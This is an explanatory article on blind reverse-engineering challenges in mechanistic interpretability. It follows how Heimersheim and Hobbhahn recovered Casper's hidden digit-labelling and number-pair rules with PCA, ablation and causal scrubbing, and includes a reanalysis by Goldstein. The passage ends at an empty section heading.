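# Blind reverse-engineering challenges: recovering a hidden algorithm from a neural network

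## What a blind challenge is and what the solver is told

In a blind reverse-engineering challenge (or blind challenge), one person builds or trains a neural network to carry out a rule, keeps the rule secret, and gives the network to someone else, who tries to work out the rule from it. The solver may be a person, a team or a computer program. The exercise belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

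In most interpretability research, nobody knows the correct answer. Whoever sets a blind challenge knows the ground truth and can mark a solution against it, while the solver has to work without knowing it.

### Inside a small network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In small puzzle networks that function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input, so the weights are roughly the program and the activations are roughly the values of its variables during one run.

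A trained network starts with random weights, which gradient descent repeatedly adjusts to reduce the error on a set of examples. Its author knows the examples and the labelling function (the secret program that assigned the labels), but may not know how the network computes its answers. An author who wants to be sure of the algorithm can instead set the weights directly so that they carry out a known program, which makes a compiled network.

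Many of the puzzles use a transformer, the design behind today's language models, shrunk to a layer or two. It takes a sequence of tokens, which might be words, characters or digits. An embedding, which works as a lookup table, turns each token into a list of numbers. Each position in the sequence then has a running sum, called the residual stream, and later parts of the network read from that sum and add their results to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions, and copies in a blend of what those positions hold. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of ordinary neurons, then processes each position separately. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final sum into logits, one score per possible answer, and the network's output is the answer with the highest logit.

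Because a transformer adds its parts' outputs together, a solver can sometimes work out what it does from its weights, without running it. Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no attention heads or MLPs. Multiplying its embedding matrix by its unembedding matrix gives a table that scores each possible next token given the current one. For example, "Obama" scores highly after "Barack". Attention makes the weights more complicated, but they are still readable in small models. MLPs are harder to read, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their paper, partly because they had much less success understanding them.

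Solvers often use two tools, principal component analysis (PCA) and ablation. PCA finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most, so a solver can plot hundred-dimensional activations in two dimensions. Solvers look for directions because single coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. Ablation replaces part of the network's internal activity with a fixed value, or one taken from another run, to see how the output changes.

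### Rule, mechanism and source program

"Solving" a network can mean at least three different things, and a toy case shows the difference. The XOR of two bits, a and b, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons can compute XOR in more than one way.

Network A computes ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

Network B computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

| a, b | Neurons in A | Output of A | Neurons in B | Output of B |
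|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B are different programs with the same outputs. Network A counts the ones and subtracts two if both bits are on. Network B adds the amount by which a exceeds b to the amount by which b exceeds a.

A solver who reports "it outputs 1 when the bits differ" has found the input-output rule, which gives the output for each input but not how the network computes it. The report is equally true of both networks. A solver who describes the counting, or the pair of subtractions, has found the mechanism, which is what the parts do and how they combine. Ablation can check that claim. Setting the second neuron to zero in network A changes only the answer for (1, 1), from 0 to 2. In network B, it changes only the answer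 for (0, 1), from 1 to 0.

A challenge can also ask for the source program, the code that the challenge's author wrote. For XOR, the author might have typed "return 1 if a and b differ", or might have taken the remainder of a + b after division by 2. The solver cannot tell which from either network. Such a challenge may therefore ask for something the network does not contain, and this is more likely when the network has learned its rule only approximately. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, set two blind challenges in February 2023 and eventually accepted a mechanism in place of the source program for one of them, as Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

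The usual tests for a mechanism may not single one out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could list every possible sub-network. Eighty-five of those sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be read as a circuit of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, or some 45,000 explanations in all. They also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. XOR has 56 logical formulas up to a modest depth, and they tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places where swapping internal activity had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect placements, including at least one for each algorithm.

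The number of explanations is high partly because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and a network with spare neurons has many such places. The number fell when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, which left it less spare capacity. Still, both algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network, so a solver's mechanism can pass every check and have a rival that passes them too. The author's answer sheet doesn't show which is right, at least for a trained network, because it records the program that generated the labels, not what the network learned from them.

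### How much the solver knows

Blind challenges vary in how much the solver is told. In the mildest form, the author names the task and hides only the method. For example, the solver is told that a transformer sorts short lists of numbers and has to explain how. This tests only the search for a mechanism. The solver can work out the right answer for any input, choose inputs that strain one part of the network at a time, and look for known methods of doing the task one by one. Méloux and colleagues call that last approach "what-then-where" and note that nobody has a systematic way of choosing which algorithms to try. Naming the task shortens the list of candidates considerably, and if the task is famous, the answer may already be published.

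A harder form also hides the task but gives the solver some information, such as the data, the network's accuracy, and a hint or two. The solver then has to discover the rule itself, but people can sometimes do this without examining the network's internals. For one of his puzzles, Casper gave as a hint a picture that was part of the secret rule. One person then found the rule "just by playing with the model", without using mechanistic interpretability, and Casper came to regret the hint.

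Unrestricted queries can reveal the answer even without a hint. XOR has four possible inputs, so four queries reveal the whole rule. For any puzzle with few enough inputs, the solver can print the full table of answers and look for a pattern. This is a good way to find an input-output rule, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can understand a network by examining its internals.

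Some organisers forbid running the network for this reason. In one challenge from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a set of experiments with the language model Claude, the solver receives the middle layers of a small text-predicting transformer and has to identify the kind of text it learned from. The solver may analyse the weights with Python in any way, but may not run the network or any of its layers. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute in London, imposed a similar ban when they asked language models to translate a game-playing network into code. Such a ban rules out ablation, which requires running the network, so the solver loses the most direct check on a proposed mechanism. Compliance also has to be checked. Goworek and colleagues told the solvers not to run the network but did not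 technically prevent it, and they relied on another AI agent to confirm afterwards that the solvers had complied.

At the far end the solver gets only the weights, or that is the idea. This form tests whether the numbers alone are enough to reveal what a network does. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network, allowed it no tools, and asked which game the network played. It answered Breakout, correctly, with 99% confidence. (The name of a game is less than an input-output rule, which would have to give the network's move in each position.)

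A solver given "only the weights" always gets some other information too, at least the shapes and order of the layers, because a bare list of numbers would be close to meaningless. The prompt for the Breakout test also labelled the input channels, including one for the player's piece, one for moving objects and one for rewards, each laid over a ten-by-ten grid. Using those labels, Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, needed three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a heatmap on which a person can spot Breakout's paddle along the bottom row. Goworek and colleagues explain that this works because an input cell that is never active in training gets no gradient, so its weights stay near their small starting values, and the first layer roughly maps where each kind of object appears. When they shuffled the weights, the strongest models'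 guesses dropped to chance, so those models were using the weights. But the labels identified the kind of object each map showed, which is a large part of the solution.

A solver can sometimes guess a familiar dataset from the network's dimensions alone. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes, so a network with that input size and ten outputs looks like a CIFAR-10 network even to someone who hasn't read its weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the weights of small image classifiers to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text. The model named CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-10 networks, but also for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It offered CIFAR-10 as a best guess, at 45% confidence, for a network whose weights Ahmed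 had scrambled.

In one control, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which changes which output stands for which class but not the computation. The model used the weights to correctly find the group of outputs that belonged together at their new positions. But it named them from memory, as if they were still in the standard order, and misnamed all nine class pairs it interpreted. This was a single run, and the network's shape did not fully determine the answer. Given a network of the same shape trained on handwritten Japanese characters, the same model described pale greyscale strokes rather than animals and vehicles. Still, correct names on a famous dataset are weak evidence that a model read them from the weights.

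An even simpler control keeps the prompt but deletes the weights, to measure how well a solver can guess from the prompt alone. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) includes this control in a test where language models choose which of six shapes a small ReLU network encodes.

### Where the exercise came from

The idea of testing methods of analysis on a machine that people already understand came from neuroscience and is older than these contests. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502 processor as if it were a brain. The Apple I and Commodore 64 used this chip, and Atari's games console used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had already photographed the 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and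 Kording chose three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours" and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

One of these was the lesion study, an older name for ablation. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, for example, because the transistors make up simple components such as adders, which one game happens to need at start-up and another does not. Similarly, ablating a neuron can show that it matters for some output without showing what it computes.

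Other methods did somewhat better but added little understanding. The switching of a few transistors correlated with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that those transistors were not directly related to it. A method related to PCA found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal, which are real features of the chip but explain little about how it processes anything. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence which others identified some of the influences correctly and missed others.

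Jonas and Kording judged these results by an old three-part account of what it means to understand a system: knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. For a network, the input-output rule is the first of these, and the mechanism covers the other two. By that standard, the methods found plenty of structure but fell well short of what an electrical engineering student learns about a processor. The test was limited because the games only started up and were never played, and because a brain differs from a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording also thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation. But nobody could dispute how the methods were graded, because the right answer was available for comparison.

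Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* called Jonas and Kording's experiments "rigged", since the scientists already knew everything about the chip. That is fine for grading a method, but it leaves out a difficulty that only a solver who does not know the answer faces, which is finding the right hypothesis among an enormous number of possibilities. Jonas and Kording themselves remark that testing a hypothesis about a system's structure is reasonably easy once somebody has the right one.

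Casper's challenges of February 2023 put solvers in that position. He complained that researchers mostly explained networks and tasks they had picked themselves, and he wanted problems that the solver had not picked. He made up two labelling functions, trained one network to classify images of handwritten digits and another to classify pairs of numbers, and published the networks without the functions. He asked solvers to recover each function's source program as pseudocode. Tests that hide a goal or a trigger instead of an algorithm are a different exercise, such as Casper's later contest to find the secret inputs that make a tampered image classifier misbehave.

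## A secret rule for labelling handwritten digits

Casper's first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1, using a rule that doesn't depend on which digit an image shows. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale digits. Casper made up a function that put about half of them in each class, and trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 images with those labels. The network's first two layers slide small filters over the image and condense the results into 400 numbers. A layer of 200 neurons takes those numbers as input, and a final layer turns the 200 activations into two logits, one for each class.

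Solvers could download the network and the images but not the labels. They also had four hints: the labels are binary, the network gets 95.58% of the test images right, the rule can be described in a single sentence, and a particular image of a handwritten 1 "may be helpful". Casper expected some people to object that nobody can find a function inside a network that hasn't fully learned it. He replied that this was the point, since real networks seldom learn a simple, elegant program either.

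The prize went to the first solver to submit the labelling function's program with a mechanistic explanation and enough evidence for it. Solvers could use any tools, and could even find the rule without looking inside the network, then use it to work out the mechanism. The prize was a donation to charity. Casper offered $500 for each of his two challenges, and Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transformer paper by Elhage and colleagues, offered $250. The full $1,500 eventually went to AI Safety Support, at the winners' request.

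### From a V-shaped plot to a rule

The winners were Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who did much of the work at a hackathon. Heimersheim, posting as StefanHex, described their solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (9 May 2023).

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started from the output. The network's answer depends only on the difference between the two logits. Each of the 200 neurons has one weight for each logit, and subtracting its class 0 weight from its class 1 weight shows how strongly it pushes the answer towards 1. The 200 resulting numbers make up the logit-difference direction. They referred back to this direction throughout.

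Next they recorded the 200 activations for every image and used PCA to plot them in two dimensions, which kept about 90% of the variation. Almost all the points fell on two lines that formed a V. Images the network labelled 0 sat at the corner, and those it labelled 1 lay further out along the two arms. This suggested that the network outputs 1 when either of two separate conditions is met, and 0 when neither is. They then fitted a line to each arm and used those two directions instead of the PCA axes, which cut across the V.

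To find out what the arms meant, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to maximise the activity of a chosen neuron or combination of neurons. The images for directions were hard to read, but those for single neurons were clearer. Some showed the upright stroke of a 1, and others showed its photographic negative, which they called an "anti-1". The "1" neurons produced the right arm, and the "anti-1" neurons produced the left. Every neuron that mattered pushed towards class 1, which fitted the idea that 0 is the default.

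Then they tried the clue picture, which was the outermost point of the right arm on the plot. The outermost image on the left arm was a handwritten 0, which didn't help them. The anti-1 shapes eventually led them to invert the clue by replacing each pixel c with 1 − c, and the inverted picture lined up perfectly with the left arm.

They still had to find the exact rule, which took some trial and error. They measured the similarity of two pictures by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. They then took an image's similarity to the clue and subtracted its similarity to the inverted clue. For an image pixel x and the matching clue pixel c, the difference is xc − x(1 − c), which equals 2x(c − 0.5). Dropping the constant factor of 2 leaves one score, the sum of x(c − 0.5) over all the pixels.

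An image belongs to class 0 if its score is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 if its score is above or below that band. (The summary at the top of the write-up mistakenly puts both cases in class 0.) About 17,000 images lie above the band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it.

They judged a candidate score by whether it cleanly separated the network's two classes and whether it tracked an image's position along the V. The second test was useful while they were still guessing, because it showed how close a wrong guess was.

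Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's final rule agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. They had no true labels to compare it with, but the disagreement on the remaining 4% doesn't necessarily mean their rule is wrong. Even Casper's own function, which is the right answer, agrees with the network on only 95.58% of the test images.

### Two formulas for the same band

Casper's function labels an image by its L1 distance from the clue, which is the sum of |x − c| over all pixels. Casper explains that images at a small or large distance get the label 1, and images at a medium distance get 0.

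This looks different from the rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, but it is almost the same. Suppose each pixel x is between 0 and 1 and each clue pixel c is exactly 0 or 1. If c is 0, then |x − c| is x. If c is 1, it is 1 − x. Both cases equal c − 2x(c − 0.5), so for the whole image:

sum of |x − c| = sum of c − 2 × sum of x(c − 0.5)

The sum of c depends only on the clue, so it is the same for every image. The distance therefore falls by 2 whenever the score rises by 1, and each band of scores corresponds to a band of distances. We can check this with four pixels and the clue 0, 1, 1, 0, for which the sum of c is 2.

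| Image | L1 distance from the clue | Score | 2 − 2 × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 (the clue) | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8 | −0.1 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 | −0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (the inverted clue) | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | −0.5 + 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −1 | 4 |

On real images the match is close but not exact, because the formula fails for the grey pixels at the edges of a handwritten stroke. The published cut-offs are large because they use pixel values from 0 to 255. Dividing them by 255 gives about −68 and −30. In Casper's terms, an image gets a 0 if its distance from the clue exceeds the sum of c by roughly 61 to 136.

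Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered the input-output rule, but their formula differs in form from the source program's. Both formulas compute one number and check whether it falls inside a band. The network instead has one group of neurons for each side of the band and outputs 0 if neither group is active enough. Network B in the XOR example is similar, with one neuron for a − b and another for b − a.

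### Why zero was the wrong value

The mechanism was still a guess based on plots and pictures. The obvious test was ablation. If the anti-1 detectors cause the network to output 1 for anti-1 images, switching them off should change those outputs to 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first switched the neurons off by setting them to zero, and almost every image moved to class 1, the opposite of what they expected. The reason was that the anti-1 detectors rest below zero when there is nothing to detect. Suppose such a neuron reads −2 on an ordinary image and rises when it sees an anti-1. Setting it to 0 doesn't switch it off but partly switches it on, and since the neuron pushes towards class 1, so does the "ablation". (A resting value below zero sits oddly with the ReLU that the write-up lists after this layer, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number.)

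They then replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value on any image in the dataset, which is a better stand-in for "nothing detected". This time the results fitted. They counted 48 "1" detectors and 31 anti-1 detectors, and ablating either group moved the network towards class 0. For images that resembled the anti-1, ablating the anti-1 detectors cut performance to 50%, while ablating the "1" detectors made hardly any difference. For images that resembled the 1, it was the other way round. A network that always answered 0 would also score roughly 50%, so the drop is consistent with class 0 being the default.

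The same problem occurs in other networks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes zero as an arbitrary replacement value that can push a model well outside its usual range of activity. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect the results of such tests and that researchers often leave unstated. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda advise against ablation in most situations and recommend swapping in activations from a run on a different input.

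### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating a single group tests only part of the hypothesis. To test the whole hypothesis at once, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022.

A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be swapped without changing the network's behaviour. If a neuron does nothing, its activation on one image should work just as well for any other image. If a neuron only measures how much an image looks like a 1, two images that look equally like a 1 should be able to trade activations. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps together, picking the donor images at random, and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains. Because the swapped activations are ones the network really produces, the test avoids the problem with setting activations to zero. It also removes any information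 the hypothesis leaves out, so the network's answers should change if it was using that information.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had sorted the 200 neurons into 48 "1" detectors, 31 anti-1 detectors and 121 that do nothing useful. They divided the images into those with scores above the band, inside it and below it. For an image above the band, such as a clear 1, the test then goes like this:

1. The 121 unused neurons take their activations from random images.
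2. The 31 anti-1 detectors ought to be inactive, so they take theirs from random images that are inside or above the band.
3. The 48 "1" detectors ought to be active, by an amount that depends on the score, so they take theirs from images with nearly the same score.
4. The final layer works out a label from these borrowed activations, and the solvers check whether it matches the network's original label.

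For an image below the band, the two groups of detectors swap roles. For an image inside the band, both groups should be inactive and borrow accordingly.

Between 93 and 94% of the labels stayed the same when the scores of swapped inputs matched to within about 1%. With looser matching, the figure dropped below 93%. The original method only allows swaps between inputs that are exactly equal under the hypothesis. With a continuous score, this would leave hardly any inputs to swap in, a limitation that Redwood Research had pointed out and was trying to fix.

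With two classes of about equal size, random labels would match half the time, so a 93 to 94% match scores about 86 to 88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect preservation. Redwood Research used a similar scale, but based it on the model's loss (a measure of its error) rather than on labels, so the comparison is rough. Its explanations of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance recovered between 72 and 88% of performance. Its first explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated text recovered only 35%, and a revised one recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of Redwood's method, wrote that a score like 95% would have made him sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct. The digit result is close to that, but it leaves about 6% of the labels unexplained.

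Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. Suppose a network is meant to compute XOR but always returns the first bit, and somebody claims that it returns the second. Returning either bit gives the right answer for two of the four inputs, so swapping the first bits leaves the average accuracy at 50%, and the false claim passes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn avoided this problem by checking whether each image kept its own label. The test also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, which is a harder problem.

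Their hypothesis also starts at the layer of 200 neurons, about halfway through the network. It explains what those neurons respond to and how the final layer combines them, and that much is well tested. It doesn't explain how the two convolutional layers compute an image's resemblance to a 1.

Casper thought the causal scrubbing was the most compelling evidence in the solution. Explanations of larger networks rarely do so well on this test. Shlegeris suspects that few people took up the method partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes their explanations look bad. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to have mostly zero weights to make them easier to read. Even their circuits (the sets of parts that perform a particular task) were not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard. In *Understanding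 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still count causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a circuit, and they say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### How much the clue gave away

Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He had expected the puzzle to last longer, and several people who tried one or both of his challenges told him they got stuck. The main reason to discount the win is the clue picture, a hint he later regretted giving.

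Somebody could get the rule from the clue without any mechanistic work. They could measure every image's distance from the clue, run the network on each image to get its label, and plot the labels against the distances. The band would be visible in the plot straight away. This alone would not have won under Casper's rules, because a winner also needed a mechanism.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also relied on the clue, first when they placed it on the plot and again when they inverted it. Casper is confident that they would have managed without it, and the plot gives some support for this. The clue was an MNIST image and the outermost point on the right arm, so anyone who looked up the most extreme image there would have found it. They would still have had to guess that the rule was built around that one image rather than around 1s in general, and the hint nearly revealed this. On the left arm,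 where they had no hint, looking up the most extreme image didn't help. It was a 0, which gets a very low score because its ink runs around the place where the 1's stroke would be.

This doubt applies less to the mechanism. Nobody could have learned from the clue that the network uses two groups of neurons, which neurons belong to each, or that class 0 is the default. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found all of this from the activations and weights, and the V shape and the two kinds of detector had appeared before they put the clue on the plot.

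## A secret rule for labelling pairs of numbers

Casper's second network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and labels the pair 0 or 1. It is a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its input is x, y and a third token that never changes, and it outputs the label at the third position. Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, and it labelled about 97% of the other half correctly.

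The hints included two pictures, one showing the correct label for every pair and one showing the network's labels. In effect, Casper had revealed the complete input-output table, though the source program and the mechanism were still secret. A reader asked what the transformer was for if the labels were already known. Casper replied that the task was to find the program behind the labels using mechanistic interpretability tools.

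### The program and one of its rows

Casper published the program in June 2023, once the contest was over. It keeps a running total, which starts at 0:

1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Raise x to the power 1.5, drop the fraction, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and the total is below −3, add 5.5.
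5. Output 0 if the total is negative, and 1 otherwise.

For x = 30, x² is 900 and 600√x is about 3,286. Raising 30 to the power 1.5 gives 164.3, and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, so step 3 adds −1.

| | y = 10 | y = 20 | y = 21 | y = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200√y | 632 | 894 | 917 | 1,265 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Step 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Step 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
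| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Step 4 has no effect here because −3 is not below −3. The label changes to 1 between y = 20 and y = 21, where 200√y passes 900, and stays at 1 for the rest of the row.

If we lay out all the pairs in a grid with one row for each x, neighbouring rows can look very different, because the remainder in step 3 changes irregularly as x grows. Row 35 is all 1s, while row 36 is 0 up to y = 41, 1 from 42 to 59, and 0 from 60 onwards. Colouring the grid by label gives irregular horizontal stripes. The points where a stripe changes colour lie along two curves (from steps 1 and 2) and a diagonal line (from step 4).

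### Two filters and an AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on this network at the same hackathon as the digit network. They estimate that the basic solution to each puzzle took about 24 working hours, plus a couple more days for Heimersheim to run the tests and write them up. Their first attempts, which included studying the attention patterns and ablating neurons, made little progress.

Freezing the attention helped. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fixed each head's attention proportions at their average over all the pairs, so that the proportions no longer depended on the input. The frozen network still gave the same answer as the original for 92.9% of pairs. They found this surprisingly high and concluded that attention does little in this network.

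That figure is less impressive than it looks because much of the pattern depends on x alone. A rule that ignores y and gives each row its more common label already matches the secret program on about 85% of pairs.

Freezing the attention does make the network much easier to analyse. What reaches the third position is now a plain sum of a constant, a contribution from x and a contribution from y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran PCA on the residual stream at this point and found the pairs labelled 0 and 1 already well separated, before the MLP had done anything. Only two of the 128 directions seemed to matter much. Along each of them, the position of a pair is one number looked up for x plus another looked up for y. Their account of the network comes down to one line:

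label 1 if a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

Here a, b, c and d are lists with one number per token, and s and t are fixed thresholds. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call each half of the condition a filter. The MLP computes the "and", which is easy for a layer of ReLU neurons.

The two thresholds drawn on the full network's PCA plot reproduce 97.4% of that network's labels. The four lists, derived from the frozen network, reproduce 97.9% of the frozen network's labels but only 91.5% of the full network's.

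They then tested the second half of the account, from the residual stream after attention to the output, with causal scrubbing, the swapping test they had used on the digit network. They made three kinds of swap:

- If only two directions matter, the other 126 can take their values from random pairs. This kept 97.1% of the full network's performance.
- If only the side of the threshold matters, each of the two values can trade places with any other value on the same side. With this added, the score was 94.1%.
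- If the MLP computes an AND, one filter's value shouldn't matter when the other filter is off. Adding these swaps as well left the score at 94.1%.

So the AND doesn't lower the score, and the losses come from dropping the smaller directions and treating each filter as either on or off. In the frozen network, all the swaps together lowered the score from 92.9% to 88.8%.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn put the loss at about 4 points in both cases, taking the full network's accuracy over all pairs, 98.6%, as its maximum possible score. But when they kept a third direction, the score was 99.3%, above that maximum. The scores probably count matches with the network's own labels, as they state in the summary of their write-up. If so, the full network lost nearly 6 points.

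Heimersheim and Hobbhahn checked the first half of their account, from the input to the two directions, less thoroughly. If the filters are right, pairs with the same value on one filter should lie along a straight line in the plot, and they did. They also pushed the residual stream in random directions to see whether their thresholds still predicted the label. The predictions held for small pushes but soon failed for larger ones, as one would expect if the MLP approximates an AND only within its normal input range.

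### Solved, with an asterisk

The goal of the contest was to recover the source program, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't supply one. They argued that nobody could recover the program from the weights because the network had not learned it. They thought the network had instead memorized the shapes in the picture, storing the training pairs in compressed form and interpolating between them.

This is believable because a transformer receives each number as a token with its own entry in the embedding table, and nothing in the input marks 30 as one more than 29. Step 3 of the program involves a power and a remainder, but x has only 113 possible values, so a list of 113 results would give the same output. Someone reading that list could discover the power 1.5 only by guessing the formula and testing it. The curves in steps 1 and 2 are no easier to recover, because the network makes its mistakes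 near them, which is where a solver would have to measure.

Even a perfect network would not be enough to recover every detail of the program. The total before step 4 is always a whole number, so adding 5 or 5.9 instead of 5.5 would give the same label for every pair.

Casper could have refused the solution, and one of the main points of the challenge had been to show that the program is hard to recover. He decided that would be wrong because the work was thorough and he saw little reasonable room for improvement, so he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk".

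Casper's one criticism was to ask why the network makes mistakes only near the curved boundaries, when it had learned the irregular stripes so well. The spacing of the training examples may partly explain this. About half of the 113 pairs in each row were training examples, which is plenty to show whether the row is mostly 0, mostly 1 or mixed. Only the examples right beside a switch show exactly where it falls, and on average there is one untrained pair on each side of a switch before the nearest training example. A learner that only filled gaps between training examples would also make its mistakes near the switches.

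### A second reading, row by row

Rick Goldstein, who had a three-month grant for interpretability research, thought the first solution had missed an algorithm. After about a month of focused work, Goldstein posted a different analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, on the forum LessWrong on 28 July 2023.

Goldstein starts from the rows of the picture, each of which follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0-1-0, or 1-0-1. To label a pair, one needs only its row's pattern and the points where the row switches. Row 30 is 0 then 1, with a switch at 20.5. Row 16 is 0-1-0, with switches at 1.5 and 48.5. Row 111 is all 0, so the label is 0 for every y.

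According to Goldstein, the network builds these patterns from four families of MLP neurons. One family pushes the output towards 1 along the whole row, and another pushes it towards 1 on the right-hand part. The other two push it towards 0, one on the left-hand part and one on the right-hand part. A 0-1-0 row, for example, comes from a push towards 1 everywhere and stronger pushes towards 0 at both ends. A small fifth family pushes the output towards 1 on the left, but Goldstein could only guess at its purpose.

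Four neurons, one from each main family, are nearly enough to reproduce the full network's answers. Goldstein added up their votes, set the other 1,020 neurons to zero and left out the rest of the residual stream. The result matched the full network's answer for 98.7% of pairs, but the four neurons did badly on many of the rows that switch twice.

Goldstein also disagreed about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had frozen all eight heads together. Goldstein repeated this, got the same 92.9%, and then let some of the heads vary again.

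| Heads allowed to vary | Agreement with the full network |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Freeing any other single head gained at most 0.4 points. Of the eight heads, all except head 2 attend more to x's position than to y's. Using a simple linear classifier on the residual stream after attention, Goldstein could recover x every time but y only 78% of the time. The working hypothesis was that attention passes on x in full, while heads 2 and 4 pass on an imprecise version of y. The network would then have exact information about which pattern a row has but slightly imprecise information about where it switches, which fits the location of its mistakes.

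This reading was not blind, because Casper had already published the program. Goldstein printed it near the top of the post, drew its two curves and diagonal line over the plots of the neurons, and added a colour key beside each row showing what the program does there. Some of the later evidence depends directly on the program. To check one neuron, Goldstein added its number for x to its number for y along the line x + y = 133, which comes from step 4, to see whether the sum stayed level. The sum was flatter than the numbers for x alone, but looked flatter still along x + y = 134, and Goldstein wondered in the post whether this was "cheating/overfitting". An earlier attempt at the network had lasted a few days and failed.

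Knowing the program affected which neurons Goldstein picked and what the plots seemed to show, but not the percentages, which compare the simplified network with the full one.

### A hand-built copy, and some doubts

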